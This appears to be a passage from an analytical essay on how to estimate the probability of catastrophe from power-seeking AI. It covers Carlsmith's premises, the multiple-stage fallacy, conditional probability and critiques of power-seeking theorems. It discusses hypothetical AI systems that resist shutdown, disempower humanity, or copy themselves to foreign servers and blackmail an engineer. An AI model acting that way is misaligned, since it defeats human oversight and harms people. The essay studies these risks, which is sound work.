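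Carlsmith thought the exercise was useful but answered that its conclusion depends on whether humanity needs all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example, and a not very competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. Let *s* be the chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing. If having all three guarantees survival, the total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × *s*.

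| Chance of survival if something on the list is missing (*s*) | Total chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 38.0% |
| 50% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 92.3% |

The list gives a low chance of survival only if *s* is low, which needs a separate argument. For Carlsmith's premises, the corresponding question is how likely catastrophe is when one of them is false. Carlsmith thought that some arguments are more conjunctive than others, and gave the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Soares agreed, but thought that survival had more requirements than catastrophe.

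Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, similarly suggested that estimators ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not only how one set of systems might cause it, much as board game players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. For example, major developers might agree to slow down and use safer AI systems to watch for dangerous ones while they worked on alignment. Lifland thought that people who imagine one system at a time fail to appreciate how many developers have to avoid causing a catastrophe.

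The number of developers might matter. If each of 20 developers independently has a 98% chance of never deploying a catastrophic system, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. With 50 developers, it is about 36%. But their chances are not independent, because developers copy one another's safeguards, which can also spread faults, and one careful group might gain the means to stop the rest.

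Carlsmith objected that a search for a good final state brings in too much, including misuse, other existential risks and merely mediocre futures, but he agreed that it is important to ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity. Lifland accepted that the wider question was harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe. Anyone with a low estimate of the risk should be able to describe at least one such state, and anyone with a high estimate should be able to explain why the world is unlikely to reach one.

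### The rival default

Bensinger argued that 5% is no less extreme than 95%, since both are very confident predictions. Christiano replied in the same thread on 3 May 2021 that an event happening and not happening are "not symmetrical" once we know that the event is a specific one. He argued that most things as specific as humans building an AI that outmanoeuvres and permanently disempowers them don't happen. In his view, people take this one seriously only because of a particular argument, so they should discuss how likely that argument is to be right.

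His reply is stronger than the general complaint that bold predictions fail, because it allows that the argument may be right. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the argument is right, in which case catastrophe follows, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is wrong. The total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 20.8%. Lowering the 1% to one in a million only reduces the total to about 20%. For someone who takes the argument seriously, the rarity of such events therefore hardly affects the total, unless it makes them lower the 20% itself.

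Astronomers who saw a moon-sized rock heading for the Earth would be right to expect human extinction, although it has never happened before, because they would be relying on an extremely well-tested theory of how objects move. There is no theory of comparable quality about the goals of future AI systems. Christiano thought the argument for AI catastrophe was brittle, since it requires that people be able to build a system capable of causing one in time, decide to build it, and fail to prevent it from turning on them despite having obvious reasons to prevent this. But he allowed that a different argument might explain several of these steps with one cause, and said people should then discuss that cause. He also thought people clearly have strong incentives to build powerful AI. He considered the typical MIRI researcher overconfident on many of these points.

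### Thorstad's criticism of the theorems

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. In a simple example, an agent can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among three others. Each of the four states has a different reward, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Exactly three-quarters of the ways to assign these rewards put the highest one in a state the agent can reach by staying on, so the agent does better by staying on under most assignments. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind, in which "most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states.

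David Thorstad, the philosopher with the one-in-five-million estimate, thinks that such theorems fall well short of what the power-seeking argument needs. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

- Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
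- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Only the last of these would produce the catastrophe. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI system could find power useful and still not want to harm everyone to get it. Turner's results are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad argues that they don't establish the last claim.

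He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. In the example with four final states, the three-quarters figure comes from treating every arrangement of rewards alike, but developers choose rewards for a purpose. To predict what will probably happen, we need to know which rewards developers will choose and what training on them will produce.

An earlier model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2015, has the same weakness. It divides the universe into regions and gives each a weight for how much an agent cares about it. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it takes the resources there whenever they are useful elsewhere. If it does care, it still takes them when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in that region. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but finds the result unsurprising, and compares the indifferent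 agent to himself grinding coffee beans. The model doesn't explain why the region where humans live would get a low weight. If designers gave that region a high weight, the agent would move resources into it.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in the models are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to moral reasons, although existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. He suggests fixes that the models don't rule out, such as having an agent estimate whether humans would consider an action a moral catastrophe and value the action less if they probably would.

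These criticisms show that the theorems can't replace the third step of the power-seeking argument, the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals. They don't show that the step is false. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because his values restrain him, and the dispute is about whether AI systems will have such values too. A system might understand what humans consider wrong and not care. His suggested fix depends on developers making a system honestly estimate human disapproval and act on it, which Soares expects to fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) extends the criticism to an informal argument from misalignment and concludes that it doesn't establish a strong enough version of instrumental convergence either.

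In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) responds to recent sceptics and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many final goals. He warns that the claim may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. But he thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, evidence about today's much weaker systems may understate the problem, and much depends on whether any AI system will ever get such a chance.

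Bales and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical of possible goals. They take this to weaken arguments for danger that rely on a claim about most possible goals, as well as some arguments against danger. One critic of instrumental convergence, for example, reached his negative results by assuming that an AI system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires.

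### Turning a default into a probability

To get from a claim about the default to an estimate, let C be the catastrophe and D the condition that nothing interrupts the course that the argument projects. Then

P(C) = P(D) × P(C|D) + P(not D) × P(C|not D).

P(C|D) means the probability of C if D holds. The calculation is the same kind that converted Bensinger's conditional 95%. Suppose someone finds the default argument very persuasive and gives a 90% chance of catastrophe if nothing interrupts the default course, but only 2% if something does.

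| P(D) | P(C given D) | P(C given not D) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 28.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 14.0% |

The first two rows differ only in how likely an interruption is. If the 90% and 2% stay fixed, a total of exactly 5% requires P(D) to be about 3.4%. Anyone that confident of an interruption should be able to say what it will be.

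The last row shows how much depends on whether interruptions work. A treaty might come too late, or a warning might lead to safeguards that only hide the problem. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance in these cases is claiming that interruptions almost always work.

D also needs a definition that doesn't mention the outcome. If D means "nothing prevents the catastrophe", then P(C|D) is 100% by definition and the default argument adds nothing. A more useful definition might be that companies keep building more capable systems with roughly today's methods and safety efforts, and no government stops them, until some systems could overpower humanity. People can then look for evidence about how likely D is, and separately about what would follow.

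Published models of AI risk also add up separate routes to catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that transformative AI has to arrive and take control, then adds the case where it is misaligned to the case where it is well aligned but doesn't accept correction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the existential outcomes that follow a specified AI catastrophe to those that occur without it, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. It treats the step from advanced intelligence to extinction as needing further argument. Neither approach gives a reliable probability by itself, but listing the routes makes it harder to accidentally give one of them zero probability.

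### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky uses a story from nuclear physics to argue that people should usually take a sound argument at face value. Early in 1939, soon after physicists learned that uranium atoms can split, Enrico Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that the splitting would release neutrons and perhaps allow a chain reaction. When asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. In a passage Bensinger quoted in the thread on Carlsmith's draft, Yudkowsky could find no physical reason for so low a figure. He considered the chain reaction "the default projection from what was already known", and thought it could be impossible only if there were physical facts not yet known.

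The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, whose reminiscences appeared after his death in 1964. Szilard had been arguing for the opposite view, and he doesn't explain how Fermi got the number. Fermi might have multiplied a list of conditions or used "ten per cent" to mean "not very likely". Without knowing which, nobody can point to a faulty step. It's also unclear whether the figure was for the release of neutrons or for a working chain reaction.

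The physics of the time partly supported Yudkowsky. Uranium has more neutrons for each proton than stable atoms of about half its weight, so splitting it leaves a surplus of neutrons. But the fragments could also lose that surplus through ordinary radioactive decay, which turns neutrons into protons. Physicists still had to measure how many neutrons came out at once. If there had been too few to sustain a chain reaction, they wouldn't have had to revise any law of physics.

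Experiments in New York and Paris soon showed that each split released more than one neutron on average, but a chain reaction was still hard to produce. Most natural uranium absorbs neutrons without splitting readily, so engineers needed very pure materials to slow the neutrons down without losing too many. When Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, each generation of neutrons was only about 0.06% larger than the one before. The team had built the reactor to run gently, so this small margin doesn't show that chain reactions were barely possible. Still, it was much less obvious in early 1939 than it is now that a chain reaction would work.

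Yudkowsky also credits Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi with higher probabilities than Fermi's. In Szilard's account, though, Rabi makes a point about the stakes rather than giving a probability of his own. He says that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard and Fermi disagreed at least partly about how to act. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

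The outcome counts somewhat against Fermi's estimate. Someone who had said 50% would have given what happened five times the probability Fermi did. But people remember the story because the chain reaction worked. Szilard had believed since the early 1930s that some element would sustain one. He first hoped it would be beryllium and then indium, but neither does. In December 1938, just before he heard that uranium had been split, he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his patent on the idea. Anyone who had believed his earlier proposals would have been wrong about two elements before being right about uranium.

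Some forecasts have also overestimated the risk of catastrophe. Around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with one of three results: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. His argument seemed reasonable to many people at the time, but none of the three had happened by 2000.

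## Check whether multiplying premises has pushed the number down

One way to test a default argument is to split it into premises and multiply their probabilities, as Carlsmith did. Yudkowsky thinks that listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities together can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith took Bensinger to be suggesting that this fallacy might explain their disagreement about the 5%.

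### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. In a passage that HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprinted, Silver explained that a 50% chance of surviving each stage ahead of him would give Trump a 2% chance overall. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki entry that quotes Yudkowsky, lists six stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Six stages at 50% each give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

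By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, from that point. Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in August, since the nomination surprised many people. According to the wiki entry, the 25% is more likely to have been the mistake. If Trump had passed four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so his chances in each of the last two should have been well above even.

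Correcting only those two stages doesn't raise the forecast very much. Four stages at 50% and a 75% chance of passing the rest give 4.7%. In a post-mortem of May 2016, which *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes, Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. To reach 12% with the last two stages at 75%, each of the first four would have needed about 63%. So the early stages were probably too low as well. (The 75% is itself only a rough guide to what Silver should have written in August, because the markets also knew how the first four stages had gone.)

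Other things went wrong besides the multiplication. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver that Silver had not built a real statistical model, and argued that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Silver also moved away from his August figures as the race went on. In early January he gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance (Fortune, 2016), while the August figures would have implied about 6% even if Trump had already passed two stages.

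### When one stage is evidence about the next

The correct rule for several premises is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

For the later premises, people often write down the probability they would give each one by itself, which can be very different.

Suppose a catastrophe requires five stages, and nobody knows whether the world is "hard" or "easy" for the people trying to prevent it. Each kind of world has a 50% chance. In a hard world every stage has a probability of 90%, and in an easy world every stage has a probability of 30%. Taken alone, each stage has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. Multiplying five of these gives 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 7.8%. But the true probability that all five happen is

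0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 0.2952 + 0.0012 ≈ 29.6%.

The product was too low by a factor of nearly four, although 60% is right for each stage on its own. The error came from treating the stages as independent, when each stage that happens is evidence that the world is hard. The first stage is three times as likely in a hard world, so once it has happened, the odds of a hard world rise from 1:1 to 3:1. The probability of the second stage is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%.

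| Stage | Chance that the world is hard, given the earlier stages | Probability of this stage, given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% |

Conditioning repairs the error completely. The estimator still multiplies five numbers, but the numbers rise as the chain goes on.

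In disputes about AI, beliefs about how technology develops can serve the same role as the hard and easy worlds. Someone may be unsure whether AI abilities grow smoothly or in sudden jumps. Sudden jumps would make alignment harder, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail without warning. They would also leave less time between the first serious damage and a complete takeover. If this person supposes that alignment turns out to be hard, they should think sudden jumps more likely, and therefore raise their probability that the damage would spread.

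Writing "given the earlier stages" beside a number doesn't guarantee that its author has conditioned on them. Silver knew about conditional probability. The wiki entry suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. A critic can test for this by asking the estimator to describe the world in which the first three stages have happened, including what people have learned and which of the estimator's present beliefs have turned out to be wrong. If the answer is "much like today", the later numbers are probably unconditional.

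Conditioning can also lower a product. Suppose someone gives two stages a probability of 60% each, without considering that the first would frighten governments enough to reduce the second to 30%. Multiplying the original estimates gives 36%, twice the correct 18%. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to have this kind of effect by serving as warnings. A trillion dollars of damage would therefore be evidence both for and against a larger catastrophe, since it would show that developers had lost control of some systems but would also alarm everyone else.

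### Moderate numbers at every stage

Most people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. This has little effect on a single estimate, but when many probabilities are multiplied together, it can determine how low the result is.

| Number of stages | Average needed for a product of 50% | Product if every stage gets 90% | Product if every stage gets 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.4% | 72.9% | 51.2% |
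| 6 | 89.1% | 53.1% | 26.2% |
| 12 | 94.4% | 28.2% | 6.9% |
| 24 | 97.2% | 8.0% | 0.5% |

A sceptic who never goes above 80% can therefore bring any claim below 1% by dividing it into enough pieces. This is a clear error of method, because the result depends on the number of pieces rather than on the evidence. One test is to split a premise in two and check whether the product stays the same. If the premise has a probability of 80% and its two parts are equally likely, each part should get about 89%. An estimator who gives each part 80% has lowered the total to 64% without new evidence.

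The wiki entry warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake. They know from the research that events given a 90% chance often happen less than 90% of the time, so they move every estimate towards 50%. In late March 2016, the markets' 75% corresponded to something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then be nominated at the convention. Both estimates might have seemed overconfident without a market to confirm them.

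Lowering the probability of each stage to allow for overconfidence can also push the total towards zero. Someone who lowers six probabilities from 95% to 85% cuts the product from 74% to 38%, and with more stages they would end up very confident that the event won't happen. If the same person had first worked out a total of 5% and then moved it towards 50%, it would have gone up. Anyone who wants to allow for overconfidence should do it once, at the end.

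Carlsmith gave his last premise 95%, so he did not avoid high numbers altogether. But adding ten percentage points to each of the other five premises raises the total from 5.1% to 12.0%. Shading several premises down, each by too little to notice, could therefore cut the total by more than half, though this doesn't show that Carlsmith did so.

To show that a particular number is too moderate, a critic has to read the premise correctly. One critic online blamed the 5% on the multiple-stage fallacy, saying the estimate allowed "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI" (AI that pursues goals by making plans). Another participant replied that this was false, and the critic accepted the correction. Carlsmith's 80% is for *strong incentives* to build systems with all three properties in his first premise, which is a much narrower claim.

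The person who made it agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy and was importantly wrong. They would have given the incentives premise about 90%, or perhaps 95% on further thought, leaving some doubt because another design might prove more attractive by the time anyone could build such systems. A third participant thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet on it, with spending of more than $1 billion a year counting as a strong incentive. The reply was that "strong" meant something much larger. Carlsmith's report gives little guidance on what counts as strong, so the dispute was partly about the meaning of the word.

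The premise also affects the total less than the criticism of it implied. Raising its probability from 80% to 95% increases the total from 5.1% to 6.1%, and raising it to 100% gives only 6.4%. If the 5% estimate has a large error, most of that error must come from elsewhere.

### Routes that skip a stage

If an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, the product is only a lower bound on its probability.

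Silver's endgame was a stage of this kind. Trump won enough delegates beforehand, so he never had to survive a convention fight. Suppose that in late March he had a 50% chance of winning a majority of delegates, which would settle the nomination, and a 50% chance of winning a contested convention if he fell short. His chance of the nomination was then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, whereas treating both stages as necessary gives 25%. The party would have resisted him at a contested convention, so the second 50% may be too high, but lowering it to 20% still gives a total of 60%.

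Carlsmith answered this objection in a reply to Bensinger. He thought nearly any catastrophe from power-seeking AI would involve systems that do serious damage and go on to disempower humanity, so his last three premises would hold. He also thought his first premise, on when the systems would become possible, was fairly easy to satisfy. That left two premises that could be false even if the catastrophe happened, one about strong incentives and one about safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. He did not think such scenarios accounted for more than about half of the risk, and he invited Bensinger to name others.

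The total risk is the product of the premises' probabilities divided by 1 − *u*, where *u* is the share of the total risk that comes from routes the premises don't cover.

| Share of the risk outside the six premises (*u*) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 10.3% |
| 67% | 15.4% |
| 90% | 51.4% |

If the routes Carlsmith left out account for half the risk, which is his upper limit, the total is about 10%. His allowance of a percentage point or two for those routes puts their share between 16% and 28%. To raise the total above 50% by this correction alone, a critic would have to believe that the missing routes account for about nine-tenths of the risk. Carlsmith told another critic that he hadn't yet heard of any that could plausibly account for more than two-thirds. Missing routes can explain part of the gap between his estimate and ones as high as Bensinger's,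 but the critic must also dispute the premises.

### The case for multiplying

None of the three faults lies in multiplication itself, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem. If each number takes the earlier stages into account, and the author then adds the probability of the other routes, the answer is as good as the numbers that went into it. Yudkowsky, however, recommends giving up the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology" in the wiki entry's quotation. He says there that he has never reasoned this way and that even Silver couldn't get away with it.

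A forecaster who joined the discussion of Carlsmith's draft said that better forecasters also commonly break questions into steps, though the forecaster's own longest chain had four. This helps with political questions because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. War can seem likely after a border clash, but asking how the clash would lead to mobilisation, and how mobilisation would lead to an invasion, usually lowers the estimate. In the forecaster's experience, the lower number tends to be better.

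Carlsmith agreed that the fallacy was a real worry, but thought that leaving a claim whole could hide how much must be true for it to hold. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. "An AI system copies itself to foreign servers and blackmails an engineer into protecting it" may sound more likely than "an AI system copies itself to foreign servers", because it explains more. It can't be, since the first claim includes the second. Listing the parts makes this error easier to see.

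A list of premises also shows other people what to dispute. Carlsmith doubted that many people who rejected his total would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them. He expected them to disagree about the premises, or to put a lot of weight on scenarios the premises don't cover. He also included an appendix with a shorter list of premises, as a first step towards addressing the worry about stages.

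### The same mistake in a high estimate

People can make the same errors when they list ways for things to go wrong. Suppose the five stages in the two-worlds example are instead safeguards that must all hold for humanity to survive. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of holding in one world and a 30% chance in the other. Someone who multiplies five unconditional probabilities of 60% gets a 7.8% chance of survival and reports a 92.2% chance of catastrophe, when the correct figure is 70.4%.

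Adding up routes to disaster can inflate the total even more. Suppose a pessimist lists ten routes and gives each a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. But if all ten depend on one common cause, so that either all of them lead to disaster or none does, the chance is only 10%. Moderate numbers cause the error here too. If the pessimist gives a far-fetched route 10% because they are reluctant to say 0.1%, the error adds almost as much to the total as a well-supported 10% would.

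Pessimists' arguments of this kind often come without numbers. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, for instance, describes the claim that an AI able to do science at a human level could quickly outperform people as disjunctive, because speed, mathematical ability or the capacity to run on more hardware might each be enough. The claim that AI will stay close to human level long enough for society to adapt would, by contrast, be conjunctive. Checking this argument means asking whether each advantage would be enough alone, and whether they all rest on the same assumption. If slow laboratory experiments limit scientific progress, for example, then thinking faster, calculating better and running on more computers will all help less than expected.

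### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether multiplying probabilities has given a sound estimate. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He reached that figure by listing five things that might prevent this, each on the assumption that the ones before it had failed.

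| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Product of the failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| After a near miss, people shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
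| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, in a passage that Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes in his reply. The blogger points out that he had explicitly conditioned on the failure of the earlier stages. He also notes that people make errors in both directions, because they often forget to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. He thinks Silver's case was different because a candidate who had passed three stages would very probably pass the rest.

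Harms answered that saying "this is conditional" does not make it so, and accused the blogger of all three faults. His best evidence is in the row about more sophisticated methods, which applies only if ordinary training has already failed to align the systems. The blogger's reasons for giving these methods a 70% chance include directing the systems' drives through reinforcement learning and training them in many environments, which are much the same methods as in the row above. Harms calls this double counting, because methods that have already failed can't be a reason for optimism about what comes next.

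Harms had partly misread the row about ordinary training. He took "RLHF" to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give answers that people rate highly. A reader commenting on his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, pointed out that the blogger had used the term as shorthand for roughly all current methods. Harms agreed that his criticism had been too narrow, although another reader thought the blogger had not used the term consistently. The correction weakens Harms's case against the 70% for ordinary training, but it makes the double counting worse, because if every current method has failed, the next stage would need substantially new methods to succeed.

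The size of the correction depends on how likely the new methods are to work. If their chance of success is 30% rather than 70%, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.0%. Systems that defeat every known method might also be better at hiding their intentions. If a near miss therefore leads to a shutdown only 30% of the time, the total rises further, to 10.6%. The double counting is an error that anyone can find by comparing two lists of reasons, but how much to correct for it is a matter of judgement about AI.

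On moderate probabilities, Harms objects to a remark that taking the "outside view" of each step, which means judging it by how similar cases usually turn out rather than by its details, leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. He replies with a parody in which humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think 99% a reasonable chance of surviving that year, but a hundred such years give a 63% chance that everyone dies. The parody leaves out that having survived the first 67 years would be strong evidence that the risk in 2093 was below 1%.

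Harms comes close to the same mistake when he disputes the 60% chance of a shutdown. He lists five things that would have to go right: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then cites the blogger's own observation that five steps at 80% each give about a one in three chance. But these steps are closely connected. An attack frightening enough for everyone to notice would also make people much more willing to band together and support a ban. To reach 60%, the five conditional probabilities need to average about 90%, which may be too high but isn't absurd.

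Harms also names routes that the five rows leave out, including deliberate misuse, a single rogue system in a world where most are aligned, and a gradual loss of human control through economic competition. The blogger had already put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI by other means at about 8%. Adding his 2.6% gives about 10.6%, so it would be a mistake to quote the 2.6% as the whole risk from AI.

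Finally, Harms suggests replacing the five stages with two: people might never build superintelligence, perhaps because a warning stops them, and if they do build it, things might still be fine. If we count a shutdown as not building it, the blogger's numbers give about an 85% chance that people build superintelligence and a 3% chance of catastrophe if they do. The product is still 2.6%, because regrouping consistent probabilities doesn't change the result, but the blogger can now consider the 3% directly. Harms thinks that anyone who puts this chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. If the blogger also found 3% too low when he looked at it alone, he would have to change the probability of at least one of the five stages.

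### Signs of the fallacy and of a sound product

| What to look at | Sign of the fallacy | Sign of a sound product |
|---|---|---|
| Later probabilities | They are the numbers the author would give each premise by itself | They change when the author supposes that the earlier premises are true |
| Reasons | An argument that must have failed at one stage supports optimism at the next | The reasons at each stage still apply after the earlier stages |
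| High probabilities | Every number is moderate, however weak the claim | Claims that nearly follow from earlier ones get 95% or more |
| Number of stages | Splitting a stage lowers the total | Splitting or merging stages leaves the total the same |
| Other routes | The author reports the product as the whole risk | The author estimates what the product leaves out and adds it |

Carlsmith's product does well on most of these. He made every premise conditional on the earlier ones, gave a high probability where he thought the claim deserved it, and included a small allowance for other routes. His two 40% figures, for the difficulty of building safe systems and for the damage growing into the disempowerment of humanity, are more doubtful. The second is conditional on safe systems being much harder to build and on some deployed systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage. If those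 conditions should have raised the second figure to 60%, the total becomes 7.7%. Raising both to 60% gives 11.6%, a little above the "more than 10%" that he adopted a year later. Going much higher would require an argument that alignment is very hard or that warnings won't help, and Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about both for reasons unrelated to multiplication.

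## Estimate the same risk in other ways and compare

An author can give each premise a probability that looks reasonable and still get a product they don't believe. Estimating the same risk in another way can reveal this. If the two methods give very different answers, at least one is wrong. Agreement should make the author only a little more confident, because the inputs to both methods came from the same person's beliefs about AI.

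### Compare the product with a direct estimate

The simplest comparison is to write down a direct estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe, then assign a probability to each premise, multiply them, and see how far apart the two numbers are. The order matters because someone who multiplies first may just adopt the result as their direct estimate.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance who reviewed Carlsmith's report, found such a gap by accident. His six probabilities multiplied to 0.4%. In a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he was a little surprised by how small this was, because he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He thought multiplying the probabilities of so many premises might have biased the result downwards, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic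 to that possibility too.

Garfinkel's two numbers differ by a factor of about five, so he can't keep both. He could raise the product to 2.1% by changing three of his premises: from 15% to 30% for safe systems being much harder to build, from 50% to 85% for a trillion dollars of damage, and from 30% to 45% for the disempowerment of humanity. If he finds these changes easy to accept, the product was probably too low. If he finds them absurd, he should give up his direct estimate of a couple of percent. He can't tell which number is wrong from the comparison alone, because his direct estimate might only repeat the figures that colleagues quote.

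People with high estimates also find gaps between their overall estimate and the product of their step probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who also reviewed the report, gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. He said in the same discussion of the reviews that he was more pessimistic than his product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. A critic who accepts that such products tend to be too low still has to ask where the 65% came from, because a direct estimate has no visible steps to examine.

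In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates made a larger comparison. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate directly how likely an out-of-control AGI was to cause a catastrophe if somebody invented one. They also gave probabilities for a modified version of Carlsmith's premises.

| Respondents | Average direct estimate | Average premises, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
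| All 42 | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts, fully or marginally | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The direct estimates are higher, as one would expect if multiplying had pushed the products down, but the gap is small and has another possible explanation. Suppose one respondent gives two premises 90% each, and another gives them 10% each. Their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But the average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%. This gap appears even though neither respondent has made a mistake, and it appears in any survey where people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the rest. Detecting the multiple-stage fallacy therefore requires comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate.

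### The superforecasters' review

The superforecasters who gave Carlsmith's argument a 1% chance were taking part in a review by Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, supported the review with a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. Some other superforecasters then joined them on a platform where Good Judgment had put the questions, and where they could challenge one another and revise their answers. The last round of updates was in May 2023.

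| Premise, given the earlier ones | Median of separate answers, 2022 | Median after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking systems do more than $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
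| The damage grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 13.5% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Medians multiplied together | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of the forecasters' own totals | 0.3% | 1% |

The median total was a third of the product of the medians in 2022 and about five times the product in 2023. Since the total was lower than the product in one year and higher in the other, the 2023 gap doesn't by itself show that the forecasters thought their premises gave too low an answer.

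Even when every forecaster does the arithmetic correctly, the product of the median premise probabilities can be higher or lower than the median total, depending on which forecasters give high probabilities to which premises. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 80% and 80%, a second gives them 80% and 10%, and a third gives them 10% and 80%. Their totals are 64%, 8% and 8%, so the median total is 8%, but the median for each premise is 80%, and those medians multiply to 64%. If the forecasters instead give 20% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 90% and 20%, the medians multiply to 4% and the median total is 18%.

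This also explains an oddity in the 2023 results. The first five medians multiply to about 0.5%, which seems to be the group's probability that AI systems disempower humanity by the route in the premises. Yet the group gave a higher probability, 1%, to an existential catastrophe by that route, which can't happen without the disempowerment. The group's figures can conflict like this even if no single forecaster held both views.

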